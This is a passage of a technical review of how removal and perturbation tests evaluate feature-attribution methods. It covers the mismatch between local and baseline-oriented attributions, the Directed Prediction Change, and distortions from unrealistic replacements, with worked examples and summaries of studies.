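The multipliers fall in equal steps from positive to negative. With three features they are ½, 0 and −½ after the division. The sum is largest when the contributions run from highest to lowest, and smallest in the reverse order. A ranking by weights therefore does well only if it happens to put the contributions in order.

Moving the baseline can turn the worst ranking into the best one, even when the model, the input and the attribution stay the same. Suppose the test replaces the features with $(-2, -2, 1)$, one unit below each actual value. The contributions are now 2, −3 and 1, the same as the gradient. In the gradient's order, the MoRF curve is 3, 1, 0, 3 and the LeRF curve is 3, 6, 5, 3, so the ABPC is +2.5. With a baseline one unit above each actual value, the ABPC is −2.5 again.

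The sizes of the changes matter as well, so a match in direction does not guarantee a good result. Both of the investor's holdings are above a baseline of zero, so removing either lowers the capital, as the positive derivatives suggest. But the gradient ranks the second investment as more relevant than the first. Its MoRF curve goes from 115,000 to 105,000 and then 0, its LeRF curve goes from 115,000 to 10,000 and then 0, and the ABPC is about −31,700. For a linear model, the gradient is certain to give the best ranking only if the replacement lowers every feature by the same amount.

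Baseline-oriented attributions can fail in a similar way if their baseline differs from the test's. In the three-feature example, integrated gradients with a baseline of $(-2, -2, 1)$ gives the relevances 2, −3 and 1. A test that replaces features with zeros would give this attribution an ABPC of −2.5, although the attribution is exactly right for its own baseline. Sarpong and Commey give an example with an interaction, the score $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients assigns ½ to each feature if the baseline is $(0, 0)$, but 0 and 1 if the baseline is $(1, 0)$, because then only the second feature differs between the baseline and the input. They regard both answers as valid, since each explains a different comparison.

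*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) also shows that, for linear models, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce the lowest possible area under the MoRF curve if the test replaces features with zeros. RISE adds a constant to every relevance, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Picard and colleagues also state that the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the selected features, but the sign is reversed. Such noise raises each feature by ½ on average, so starting with the largest weights pushes the score up. In the three-feature example, the expected MoRF curve is 3, 4, 4.5, 3 for the gradient's order and 3, 1.5, 2, 3 for the opposite order. The gradient would be optimal if the test subtracted the noise instead. If the noise averaged zero, the expected score would not change, and every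 order would tie. The corrected result still supports their conclusion that which attribution does best can depend on the replacement, even when the model is linear.

### The four sign cases

Iselborn and colleagues broke the problem down by the sign of the attribution and the direction of the replacement. Suppose that raising a feature raises the score, so that a correct local attribution is positive and an incorrect one is negative. The positive value tends to place the feature early in the MoRF order, where a fall in the score improves the result, while the negative value tends to place it early in the LeRF order, where a rise does.

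| Attribution | Replacement | Prediction change | Effect on the result | Does the test judge correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, correct | lowers the feature | negative | improves it | yes |
| Negative, incorrect | lowers the feature | negative | worsens it | yes |
| Positive, correct | raises the feature | positive | worsens it | no |
| Negative, incorrect | raises the feature | positive | improves it | no |

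Suppose a loan applicant has a below-average income and the model favours higher incomes, so the gradient for income is positive. If the baseline is the average applicant, replacing the applicant's income with the baseline value raises it, and the model's score goes up. The test then penalises a correct attribution, as in the third row. An attribution with the wrong sign would benefit from the same replacement, as in the fourth row.

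The test gives the right result whenever the replacement lowers the feature's value and the wrong result whenever it raises it. This also holds for a feature that lowers the score when it increases, because the correct attribution and the change in the prediction both switch sign. A local attribution describes the effect of increasing the feature, while a removal test measures the effect of moving it from its baseline value $x'_i$ to its actual value $x_i$. The two agree in sign only if that move is also an increase, so the alignment requirement is $x_i > x'_i$.

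Iselborn and colleagues describe the cases differently, and some of their signs don't fit their own definition of PC. For a feature that raises the score, they give a positive PC when the replacement lowers the feature, but the score then falls, so PC is negative. They conclude that the test is right only when the attribution and the perturbation have the same sign. The table contradicts this, because the test is right in the first row, where the signs differ, and wrong in the third, where they agree. Their broader point still holds, because PC does not include the direction in which the replacement moved the feature. They propose a modified measure, the Directed Prediction Change, that does.

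How often the problem arises depends on how the experimenter codes the data. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and removed pixels turn black, no replacement raises a feature, so the signs always match. The sizes may still differ, because replacing a pixel that is already black changes nothing, however steep the gradient is. Many models instead receive standardized data, in which each feature has a mean of zero. If a feature's values are spread evenly around that mean, replacing it with zero raises it in about half of all inputs. The original pixel-flipping test also changed features in both directions, raising the white pixels and lowering the black ones.

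### When a removal test provably ranks correctly

Iselborn and colleagues proved that the test gives the right answer for baseline-oriented attributions under certain conditions. Their Theorem 1 uses Sensitivity-N, the property that the relevances of any $N$ features add up to the drop in the score when all $N$ are set to their baseline values. The attribution must satisfy Sensitivity-N, for every $N$ from 1 to $d$, at every input that a removal run can pass through between $x$ and the baseline $x'$. Its ranking of the features must also stay consistent across these inputs. If both conditions hold, the attribution is optimal under PC for $x$.

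The proof is by induction on the removals. Under Sensitivity-1, the relevance of each feature equals the drop from removing it alone, so removing the feature with the highest relevance causes the largest drop. The assumptions also cover the altered input, so removing the remaining feature with the highest relevance for that input again causes the largest drop. Because the ranking is consistent, the experimenter can keep using the original one, and every step of the MoRF run causes the largest drop available.

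The assumptions are very strong. If Sensitivity-N holds for every $N$, removing a feature lowers the score by the same amount whichever other features are missing, so the score is additive over removals. The consistent ranking then follows, because the drop caused by a remaining feature cannot change as others are removed. The best ranking also follows without an induction. Removing the $k$ features with the highest relevances gives the lowest score possible after $k$ removals, so the MoRF curve is as low as possible at every point, and the LeRF curve is as high as possible.

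An attribution that meets these conditions exists only if the features do not interact along the removal paths. Linear models and sums of single-feature functions satisfy this requirement, but the score $x_1x_2$ does not. The theorem therefore does not cover deep networks in general, which people use largely because they can represent interactions.

The theorem also covers a linear classifier whose curves show probabilities, as long as there are only two classes. The probability of a class rises and falls with its logit, so the removals that give the lowest logit also give the lowest probability. However, the attribution and the test must use the same baseline. On a linear model, integrated gradients is guaranteed an optimal result only if its baseline values are the ones that the test substitutes for the removed features.

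### Experiments on credit records and skin images

Iselborn and colleagues then tested PC with both kinds of attribution on tabular data and images. The tabular dataset, HELOC, comes from the credit-scoring company FICO and records whether people repaid a home equity line of credit. They dropped the three features with the most missing values and all records that still had gaps, which left 8,290 records with 20 features. For the images, the models had to separate benign from malignant skin lesions in data from the ISIC challenges of 2016 to 2020. After merging the collections and removing duplicates, they had 77,227 images, about 80% of them benign.

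They trained a linear model and a deep network on each dataset. The deep network for the HELOC credit data had seven hidden layers, and the one for the ISIC skin images was InceptionV1. On HELOC, the deep network was hardly better than the linear model. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, was 79.7%, compared with 79.5% for the linear model. On ISIC, the deep network reached 92.9% and the linear model 83.0%.

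The experiments covered 4,744 configurations, each a method with particular settings on one model. LIME accounts for 4,530 of them because it has many settings to vary. The gradient has one configuration per model, and integrated gradients has eight. The test replaced features with zero, which is the dataset mean because all the data were standardized. The summary measure was the weighted ABPC.

The baseline-oriented methods, integrated gradients and DeepLiftSHAP, scored higher on PC than the local methods on all four models. DeepLiftSHAP approximates Shapley values by applying DeepLIFT with many reference inputs. The gradient scored only slightly better than random relevances, even on the linear models, where it is exactly the weight vector.

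For the linear models, this result follows from the design of the test. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient ranks the features identically for every input. The ABPC is then a sum of the contributions $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ with fixed multipliers. When the baseline is the dataset mean, $x_i - x'_i$ averages to zero over the dataset. The gradient's average ABPC on the logit is therefore exactly zero for any linear model and dataset, which is also the expected result of a random ranking. The same argument applies to the weighted ABPC. Iselborn and colleagues drew their curves with probabilities, so their results could differ slightly from zero.

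The four local methods besides LIME also don't provide four separate pieces of evidence on a linear model. SmoothGrad averages gradients that are all identical, so it equals the gradient. Guided backpropagation also equals the gradient, because it changes only how signals pass back through a network's rectified linear units, and a linear model has none. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when one adds noise to the input, is zero for every feature, so it gives no ranking.

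The deep networks are more informative because their gradients vary between inputs, so the result can't be derived in advance as it can for the linear models. To isolate the effect of the input factor, Iselborn and colleagues compared integrated gradients with a version that leaves out the multiplication by $x_i - x'_i$. This version is the average gradient between the baseline and the input, which they call a pseudo-local attribution. It scored consistently lower on PC than the full method on both deep networks. It also scored lower on both linear models, but there it equals the gradient, so this adds nothing new. DeepLiftSHAP also scored lower without its input factor.

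This comparison is the best evidence that the mismatch matters beyond linear models. The two versions use the same gradients at the same points and differ only in whether they account for the direction and length of the replacement step. However, part of the full version's advantage requires no knowledge of the model. Replacing a feature that already has its baseline value cannot change the score, and the full version gives that feature zero relevance.

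### A defect of the test or a different question

Iselborn and colleagues call the gradient's near-random score problematic because the weights of a linear model are well established as a correct explanation of it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports their view of the gradient. Someone who knows that a function is linear, along with its gradient and its value at one point, knows the whole function and could work out the result of any replacement, including every point on both perturbation curves. The low score therefore means that ranking features by gradient is a poor way to choose which ones to replace with the mean, not that the gradient misrepresents a linear model.

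That is useful to know if the user cares about replacement. Ancona and colleagues say that people usually want to know the effect of a feature's presence, which a baseline-oriented attribution describes. They see local attributions as suited to a separate task, finding out how to change the input to change the output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise describes switching a feature off as a much more natural question to explain than an infinitesimal change. Unlike the gradient, this approach requires someone to choose reference values, which the textbook notes is hard.

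A loan applicant might want to know why their score is lower than an average applicant's and what to improve. A baseline-oriented attribution answers the first question and gives a below-average income negative relevance, while a local attribution answers the second and gives income positive relevance. A removal test with mean replacement checks only the baseline-oriented attribution.

Han and colleagues found that the attribution methods that performed best depended on how the features were perturbed. They used the World Health Organization's life-expectancy data and a version of HELOC, with linear models and neural networks of different sizes, and explained 100 predictions per model. They selected the top or bottom features of each attribution and either set them to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. When they set features to zero, integrated gradients, gradient × input, occlusion, LIME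 and KernelSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) did best. When they added noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The pattern held across the datasets and models, and for both top and bottom features.

They measured the absolute change in the output, so it made no difference whether a perturbation raised or lowered the score. The mismatch in sign therefore cannot explain their result, and the mismatch in size must play a part. In a linear model, for example, setting a group of features to zero changes the score by the sum of their $w_i x_i$. Adding independent noise of equal strength to the same features changes it by a random amount whose typical size is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. This size does not depend on the feature values, so multiplying the weights by the input can only make the ranking worse.

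Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits the model on one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the closest linear model. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile unless one specifies the perturbations it should predict. For linear models this distance is zero, so the theorem does not rule out an explanation that is accurate on all altered inputs. For these models they prefer methods that recover the weights, and for continuous data they recommend the gradient and SmoothGrad, which scored lowest in the removal tests with mean replacement.

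On deep networks, a low test score for the gradient is harder to interpret, because the gradient may be a poor guide to all but tiny changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as a feature grows and then stays flat. For an input on the flat part, the gradient is zero, yet resetting the feature to its baseline lowers the output from 1 to 0. Accounting for the direction and length of that step would not help, because zero times any factor is still zero.

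*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* describes another such case, a linear function with a small, rapid wiggle added to it. The gradient at a point then depends mainly on the wiggle and reveals almost nothing about the overall trend. It is still the correct derivative, but few users would want it as an explanation. A removal test on a deep network gives a low score in either of these cases, but it also does so when the gradient is a good guide and the replacement moved the features in the opposite direction, so the score alone can't identify the cause.

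Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing local and baseline-oriented attributions separately because they capture different aspects of the model. Under this rule, a removal test with a fixed baseline can rank integrated gradients against occlusion if both use the test's baseline. If the test ranks the gradient below both, that isn't evidence that the gradient is wrong about small changes.

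## Ways to restore the match between attribution and perturbation

An experimenter can fix the mismatch by changing either the test or the attribution. In the test, they can correct the sign of each change in the score, so that a correct local attribution gets credit whether the replacement raises or lowers a feature's value. Alternatively, they can convert the attribution into a prediction of how the replacement will change the score.

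### Directed Prediction Change

Iselborn and colleagues repaired the test with a measure they call the Directed Prediction Change (DPC). It keeps the removal orders and replacements of the ordinary test and changes only how each step counts. If step $k$ replaces feature $i$, then

$$\mathrm{DPC}_k = \operatorname{sgn}(a_i)\,\operatorname{sgn}(x_i - x'_i)\,\mathrm{PC}_k ,$$

where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The difference $x_i - x'_i$ is the amount removed.

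For the loan applicant with a below-average income, the gradient and PC are positive but the amount removed is negative. The product is therefore negative, so the step now counts as a drop, as it should for a correct attribution. For a linear model and its exact gradient, every step equals $-|w_i(x_i - x'_i)|$, so no step counts as a rise.

In the paper's printed formula, the second factor is instead the sign of the baseline value that replaces the feature's original value. Iselborn and colleagues used a baseline of zero, so their formula, read literally, makes every DPC zero. Their results are not all zero, so their code must use a different sign. The paper's explanation refers to the direction of the perturbation, which could mean the direction of the feature's move from $x_i$ to $x'_i$. But that sign would turn every correct step into a rise, while the measure rewards early drops. A correct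 gradient gets credit only if the second factor is the sign of the amount removed. This sign also fits the paper's formula for Infidelity, which multiplies each relevance by the amount removed.

DPC suits only local attributions, because a baseline-oriented relevance already includes the direction of the replacement and DPC would count it twice. Iselborn and colleagues therefore use PC for baseline-oriented attributions and DPC for local ones.

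### Signed or absolute ranking under DPC

In the three-feature example, the model was $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$, the input was $(-1, -1, 2)$ and the baseline was zero. The gradient, $(2, -3, 1)$, had an ABPC of −2.5, the lowest possible. Removing $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ changes the score by +2, −3 and −2, while the DPC steps are −2, −3 and −2. Adding the DPC steps to the original score of 3 gives a corrected curve for each removal order, and the ABPC is calculated from these curves as before. The table also includes two wrong attributions, one with every sign reversed and one with the wrong sign for $x_3$ only.

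| Relevances | Ranking | MoRF curve | LeRF curve | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −3, 1 (gradient) | signed | 3, 1, −1, −4 | 3, 0, −2, −4 | −0.5 |
| 2, −3, 1 (gradient) | absolute | 3, 0, −2, −4 | 3, 1, −1, −4 | +0.5 |
| −2, 3, −1 (all signs wrong) | signed | 3, 6, 8, 10 | 3, 5, 7, 10 | −0.5 |
| −2, 3, −1 (all signs wrong) | absolute | 3, 6, 8, 10 | 3, 5, 7, 10 | −0.5 |
| 2, −3, −1 (one sign wrong) | absolute | 3, 0, −2, 0 | 3, 5, 3, 0 | +2.5 |

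With a signed ranking, the exact gradient still gets a negative ABPC, because $x_2$ ranks last with its weight of −3, yet removing it causes the largest corrected drop. With an absolute ranking, $x_2$ comes first and the ABPC rises to +0.5, the highest value an attribution with all the correct signs can reach.

Iselborn and colleagues do not state which ranking they used for DPC. Two clues suggest a signed ranking, but they are not conclusive. In their proof that PC ranks baseline-oriented attributions correctly, they remove the feature with the largest attribution value first. In their results for the linear credit model, all the methods, including the gradient, have DPC results between about −0.0006 and zero, whereas an absolute ranking should put the exact gradient clearly above zero, as in the example. Users of such tests need to know which ranking was used. The *User guidelines* for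 Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics, list this choice among the settings that usually influence results significantly.

Under a signed ranking, DPC has a serious defect because it cannot distinguish an attribution from its exact opposite. Reversing the sign of every relevance swaps the MoRF and LeRF orders and flips the sign of every step. These two effects cancel, so the ABPC stays the same for any model. In the table, the gradient and its negation both score −0.5. Zero also stops being the natural baseline for ABPC, because random relevances score above zero on average if positive weights dominate the model and below zero if negative weights do.

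An absolute ranking avoids both problems but can raise the score for errors in the lowest-ranked features. The attribution with the wrong sign for $x_3$ scores +2.5, five times the gradient's result, because the wrong sign turns a drop into a rise early in the LeRF order, which widens the gap between the curves. The MoRF curve by itself ranks the two attributions correctly here, with an AOPC of 3.75 for the gradient and 2.75 for the faulty attribution. Reporting the two curves separately is therefore safer under DPC than reporting only the gap.

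One could also test the signs without ranking the features. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) did this for models built on attention, the mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input. It checked whether the sign of a feature's relevance agrees with the feature's effect on the prediction. Most of the explanation methods had trouble with this test. Raw attention weights did worst, and multiplying them by the gradient helped greatly.

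DPC also corrects only the direction of each step, not its size. In the investor example, both derivatives are positive and both holdings are above zero, so DPC equals PC at every step and the gradient's ABPC stays at about −31,700.

Dividing each change by the feature movement that caused it would also correct the size. In a linear model, $\mathrm{PC}_i / (x'_i - x_i)$ is exactly $w_i$, which gives 1.05 and 10 for the investor. DFKI lists a variant of the removal test that normalizes the drop by the input difference, but its purpose there is to remedy unnatural inputs. This variant would help with local attributions only if the difference kept its sign, and it is undefined for a feature already at its baseline.

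### How DPC compared with Infidelity

On the linear models, the gradient ranked well above the other methods by DPC, as intended, and DeepLiftSHAP often ranked below random relevances on the credit data. The methods' results overlapped more on the deep networks. Leaving the input factor out of integrated gradients, which had lowered the method's PC, raised its DPC on both networks, though less clearly on the skin images.

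Iselborn and colleagues then compared DPC with local Infidelity, which they computed by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the standardized features. A good attribution has a high DPC and a low Infidelity, so the rank correlation between the two measures is negative when they agree. They analysed LIME separately because its many settings would have dominated the comparison with other methods. They also counted the LIME settings in the Pareto set, meaning those that no other setting beat on both measures.

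| Model | Correlation without LIME | Correlation for LIME alone | Pareto set for LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit data, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 | 9 of 729 |
| Credit data, deep | −0.42 | +0.70 | 21 of 729 |
| Skin images, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 | 11 of 1,536 |
| Skin images, deep | −0.42 | −0.64 | 13 of 1,536 |

The correlations without LIME all have the expected sign, but −0.42 is weak support for the paper's claim that DPC measures the same property as local Infidelity. The sample is also lopsided, because 24 of the 46 settings on each credit model are versions of DeepLiftSHAP, half with the input factor and half without. Much of the correlation may arise because both measures give better scores to the versions without that factor.

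For LIME, two of the four correlations contradict the claim. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to outliers and the narrow range of the Infidelity values, and they see the disagreement as evidence for DPC. The narrow range plausibly explains the −0.07. On the linear skin-image model, the Infidelity values of the LIME settings differ by less than 1%, so small errors can change their ranking. But such errors pull a correlation towards zero, so they cannot easily produce the +0.70 across 729 settings. That correlation looks like a systematic disagreement about which explanations are good.

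One group of outliers came from LIME settings whose regularization, a penalty on large coefficients, was so strong that every relevance was close to zero. Infidelity ranked these settings last, while DPC scored them near zero and ranked some other settings below them. Iselborn and colleagues prefer DPC here because users can easily spot an empty explanation but not a wrong one that looks plausible. However, there is a sensible reason to rank the empty explanation last. An explanation with all relevances at zero predicts that the score will never change, so if it has the worst Infidelity, all the other settings predicted the effects of noise at least as well.

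On the linear skin-image model, LIME settings that replace patches with the dataset mean scored better on Infidelity, while those that use the image's own mean scored better on DPC. Iselborn and colleagues prefer the DPC result because the image's own mean is a more local replacement. Comparing the attributions with the model's weights, which are known exactly, would have been a more direct check.

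Two unrelated rankings would produce small Pareto sets too, so the small sets they also cite do not show that the measures agree on the best settings. For unrelated rankings of $n$ settings, the expected size is $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$, or about 7 for 729 settings and 8 for 1,536. All four observed sets are larger than this, and full agreement would leave a single setting.

The gain in speed is clearer. DPC used 40 model evaluations per skin image instead of Infidelity's 640, which gave it a median speedup of 9.91 over 20 runs. The ratio of the mean running times was 8.30. Both figures are below the 16-fold reduction in evaluations, partly because the DPC code processed batches of inputs less efficiently. A single run also gives both PC and DPC, whereas Infidelity needs a separate set of perturbations for each kind of attribution. Iselborn and colleagues also count DPC's repeatability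 as a reason to trust it, though a repeatable measure avoids only sampling error and can still be biased.

An older measure combines a ranking with small random changes and needs no sign correction. The prediction gap on important features (PGI), as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes it, adds Gaussian noise to the $k$ highest-ranked features and averages the absolute change in the score:

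$$\mathrm{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|s(x) - s(x')|\,\right],$$

where $x'$ is here the noisy input. The final result is the area under this quantity as $k$ varies. Taking the absolute change makes the direction of the noise irrelevant, but it also hides wrong signs. An attribution with every sign reversed gets the same PGI if the test ranks features by absolute value. The noise also brings back the sampling error that DPC was designed to avoid.

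### Grouped features and large steps

Iselborn and colleagues acknowledge that DPC works less well on images, and they suspect that grouping pixels is one cause. Each step replaces thousands of pixels at once, and DPC takes the signs of their summed relevances and their summed perturbations. Values with opposite signs within a group can then cancel in a misleading way.

Suppose a linear model has weights of 3 and −2 for two pixels, and the amounts removed are −1 and +2. Removing the pixels one at a time gives DPC steps of −3 and −4, both correct. When the pixels are removed together, their summed relevance and summed amount removed are both +1, so DPC leaves the score change of +7 as it is. This rise counts against an attribution that is exactly right. Multiplying each relevance by its own amount removed before adding would fix the sign, because the sum $3(-1) + (-2)(2) = -7$ correctly predicts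 a rise of 7.

The size of the replacements is a more basic problem, because a local attribution describes only the effect of small changes. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, illustrate this with a detector of unusual values. Its probability is $1/(1+e^{-x^2})$, which grows as the single feature $x$ moves away from zero in either direction. At $x = -0.5$ the probability is 0.56 and the gradient is negative. Raising $x$ to 0 lowers the probability to 0.50, which is consistent with the gradient, but raising it further to 1 increases the probability to 0.73.

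In this example, DPC counts the gradient as correct if the baseline is 0 and as wrong if it is 1. The attribution is the same in both cases and describes the model correctly near the input. Potyka and colleagues point out that the range in which any sign can be right depends on the input, and here it shrinks as $x$ approaches zero.

They also prove that any attribution whose signs are right in the neighbourhood of every input must essentially agree in sign with the gradient. For a differentiable model with continuous features, one can therefore check local signs by comparing the attribution with the gradient instead of removing features. A perturbation test is more useful when the model has no usable gradient or when the user cares about a wider neighbourhood than the gradient describes.

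Iselborn and colleagues suggest trying DPC with small perturbations instead of replacing features with a baseline. If each perturbation lowered its feature by the same amount, ordinary PC would be enough, because it already ranks a linear model's gradient correctly under that kind of change.

### Making the attribution predict the replacement

The other repair keeps the test unchanged and multiplies each local attribution by the amount removed. The product, $a_i(x_i - x'_i)$, predicts how far the score will drop when the test replaces feature $i$. Unlike DPC, it accounts for size as well as direction, so it ranks the features correctly in both the three-feature and investor examples.

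The baseline in this product must again be the one the test uses. Ancona and colleagues note that gradient × input and LRP implicitly assume a baseline of zero, so neither matches a test that replaces features with a nonzero mean. They also note that the baseline has to be a possible value of the feature, so the model cannot tell a missing feature from one that really has that value. The multiplication cannot remove this ambiguity.

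For perturbations other than a fixed baseline, one can choose the distribution of perturbations first and then compute the attribution that predicts their effects best. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the attribution that minimises Infidelity for a given distribution is a least-squares solution. If $I$ is the random amount subtracted from the input, then

$$a^{*} = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[I I^{\top}\right]\right)^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[I\,\big(s(x) - s(x - I)\big)\right],$$

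provided that the inverse exists. For a linear model this always gives the weights. For other models, Sarpong and Commey see a tension between describing the model at the input itself and describing it on average over the neighbourhood that the perturbations cover.

A good test result for the product does not confirm that the gradient describes small changes well, which DPC at least attempts to test.

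*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows how much a shared reference can matter in an experiment on a network's internal connections. The network was flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's motion vision whose wiring follows a map of the fly's brain. Dhawan attributed the model's behavior to 604 classes of connections between cell types rather than to input features. There were few enough classes to intervene on each one separately and measure its true effect, which provided a ground truth that is usually missing.

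He used three interventions. One set a connection to zero, another replaced its current with the average from other film clips, and the third inserted the current from a different stimulus. Edge attribution patching, one of the two attribution methods tested, estimates the effect of setting a connection to zero by multiplying the connection's strength by the gradient with respect to that strength. To match an intervention that inserts a replacement current $r_j$, Dhawan subtracted the predicted effect of the inserted current:

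$$a_j = w_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j} - \left\langle \nabla_u M,\, r_j \right\rangle .$$

Here $M$ is the model's response, $w_j$ is the connection's strength, and $u$ is the neurons' input currents. This is the same idea as multiplying by $x_i - x'_i$ instead of by $x_i$. Dhawan adapted integrated gradients in a similar way. The table gives the rank correlations between the attributions and the measured effects, averaged over ten models, for an ordinary moving grating and for one that inverts its contrast as it moves.

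| Attribution assumes | Intervention inserts | Patching, ordinary | Patching, inverting | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, inverting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.777 | 0.614 |
| Zero | Average | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.122 | 0.007 |
| Average | Average | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.565 | 0.385 |
| Zero | Other stimulus | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.218 | −0.061 |
| Other stimulus | Other stimulus | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.638 | 0.118 |

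For attribution patching on the ordinary grating, the correlation drops from 0.900 to 0.190 when the attribution assumes zero but the intervention inserts an average current. Matching the two brings it back to 0.884. Matching also raises the average correlation over both gratings from 0.132 to 0.783 among the connections with the largest effects, so the drop is not due to the many connections with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise.

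Integrated gradients recovers less, especially on the contrast-inverting grating. One likely reason is that it changes all 604 connections together along its path, while the interventions change one at a time. A shared reference does not remove this difference. The results for the inverting grating are also less reliable, because most of the ten models responded to it only very weakly.

Finding the most important connections depended much less on the match. The chance that attribution patching ranked one of the 20 most influential connections above another connection was 0.927 when both attribution and intervention used zero, 0.933 with the mismatch and 0.970 after matching to the average current. The method's own top 20 included about 10 of these 20 connections with the mismatch and 13 after matching. In a removal test, such a mismatch would therefore disturb the early MoRF steps less than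 a correlation of 0.190 suggests. The experiment covers only one model architecture, and Dhawan removed connections one at a time rather than cumulatively.

### Outputs that rise when evidence disappears

A removal test can also go wrong because AOPC assumes that removing evidence for a decision lowers the score. This holds for the score of the predicted class, but many yes-or-no classifiers have a single logit that is positive for one answer and negative for the other. When the logit is negative, removing evidence for the decision raises it towards zero. If one input's logit falls from 2 to 0 and another's rises from −2 to 0, their contributions to the AOPC cancel, even though both attributions identified the evidence.

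Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, met this problem with a model that reads electrical brain activity (EEG) and decides whether a person is moving, or imagining moving, the left or the right fist. They multiplied each input's result by the sign of its original logit:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{adapted}} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \operatorname{sgn}\big(s(x)\big)\sum_{k=1}^{L} s(x) - s\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big)\right\rangle .$$

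They also changed the removal order to match, removing the electrodes with the most positive relevance first for a positive decision and those with the most negative relevance first for a negative one. Together, the two changes amount to explaining and measuring the evidence for whichever answer the model gave. The changes do not correct for the direction in which a replacement moves a feature, which DPC is meant to do.

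Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues tested the best of their five trained models on 596 recordings. They removed ten electrodes one after another, replacing each signal with the average over all electrodes. The recordings were already centred on that average, so the replacement should be close to zero, which is the implicit baseline of gradient × input. The adapted AOPC was 0.804 for LRP, 0.340 for gradient × input and 0.052 for a random order. They also report the scores as multiples of the random score, 15.5 for LRP and 6.6 for gradient × input, but these ratios are unstable because the random score is so close to zero. The LRP score varied widely between recordings, with a standard deviation of 0.860.

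They also averaged the heatmaps over all recordings and used the average as one fixed removal order. This gave an AOPC of 0.393 for LRP and 0.096 for gradient × input. Because an averaged map mixes left and right decisions, they ranked its electrodes by absolute relevance but still measured a signed change. Electrodes with evidence against a decision could therefore be removed early and lower the AOPC. The averaged maps may do worse partly because of this ranking rule, not only because a single order cannot suit every recording.

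## Whether the score falls because of the lost feature or because of its replacement

Even when the attribution matches the replacement, the model may not respond sensibly to an input with replaced features. A photograph with grey holes, for example, is unlike anything in the training data of a classifier that learned from ordinary photographs. If a hole covers a dog's ears, the classifier's score for "dog" may fall because the ears are missing or because the hole itself affects the score. Researchers call a difference between a model's training inputs and its later inputs a distribution shift.

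On paper, one can separate the two effects. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the altered image and $\bar{s}$ the average score of all realistic images that share its untouched pixels. Then

$$s(x) - s(\tilde{x}) = \big(s(x) - \bar{s}\big) + \big(\bar{s} - s(\tilde{x})\big).$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the feature, and the second is the effect of the replacement. Suppose the score is 0.9 for the original photograph, 0.4 with a grey rectangle over the ears, and 0.7 on average for realistic images with the same visible pixels. The lost ears then account for 0.2 of the drop and the rectangle for 0.3. A removal test gives only the total of 0.5, and nobody can compute $\bar{s}$ exactly for photographs. The rectangle's share matters because it can differ between attributions. Each attribution determines where the holes go and what shape they have, and both can change how much the replacement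 affects the score.

The disturbance caused by the replacement can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design on images altered in this way, and these reached 63.53%. Lost information therefore explains only about 13 points of the 76-point drop.

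### A network with a known answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, studied the problem with a network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew the correct attribution. The network takes an image with patches of several known colours on a plain background and classifies it by which of these colours covers the most pixels. Every pixel in a patch counts equally, for its own colour and against the others, and background pixels don't count.

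Training a network on such images would not have reliably established which features it uses. In a separate experiment, a trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects near the edge of the image, although the designers had meant the objects in the centre to matter too. Comparing attributions with the intended features would therefore have penalised a correct one.

The hand-made network ignores colours it was not built to recognise. Zhang and colleagues also built a version that reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. In this version, any pixel of such a colour activates extra channels with random connections to the part of the network that counts pixels. The background is very dark grey (20 on a scale from 0 to 255), so even black, a common baseline, can be one of these colours.

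They ranked attribution methods by how well each method's attributions matched the true evidence for the class, then ranked the methods again with each of three perturbation tests. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the true ranking.

| Test | Network that ignores unknown colours | Network that reacts to them |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
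| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar inputs made every test less accurate, and the insertion ranking became unrelated to the true ranking. It is less clear how much a real network would distort the results, because Zhang and colleagues designed the reaction to unfamiliar inputs themselves. The correlations are also imperfect for the network that ignores unknown colours, possibly in part because the true ranking is based on overlap with the relevant pixels, whereas deletion and insertion depend on the order of the pixels.

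### When a replacement favours one class

A replacement can also look like evidence for a class. If a time-series classifier has learned that flat stretches are typical of one class, overwriting a stretch with zeros supports that class. The class's score then stays high even when the attribution correctly marked the stretch as relevant.

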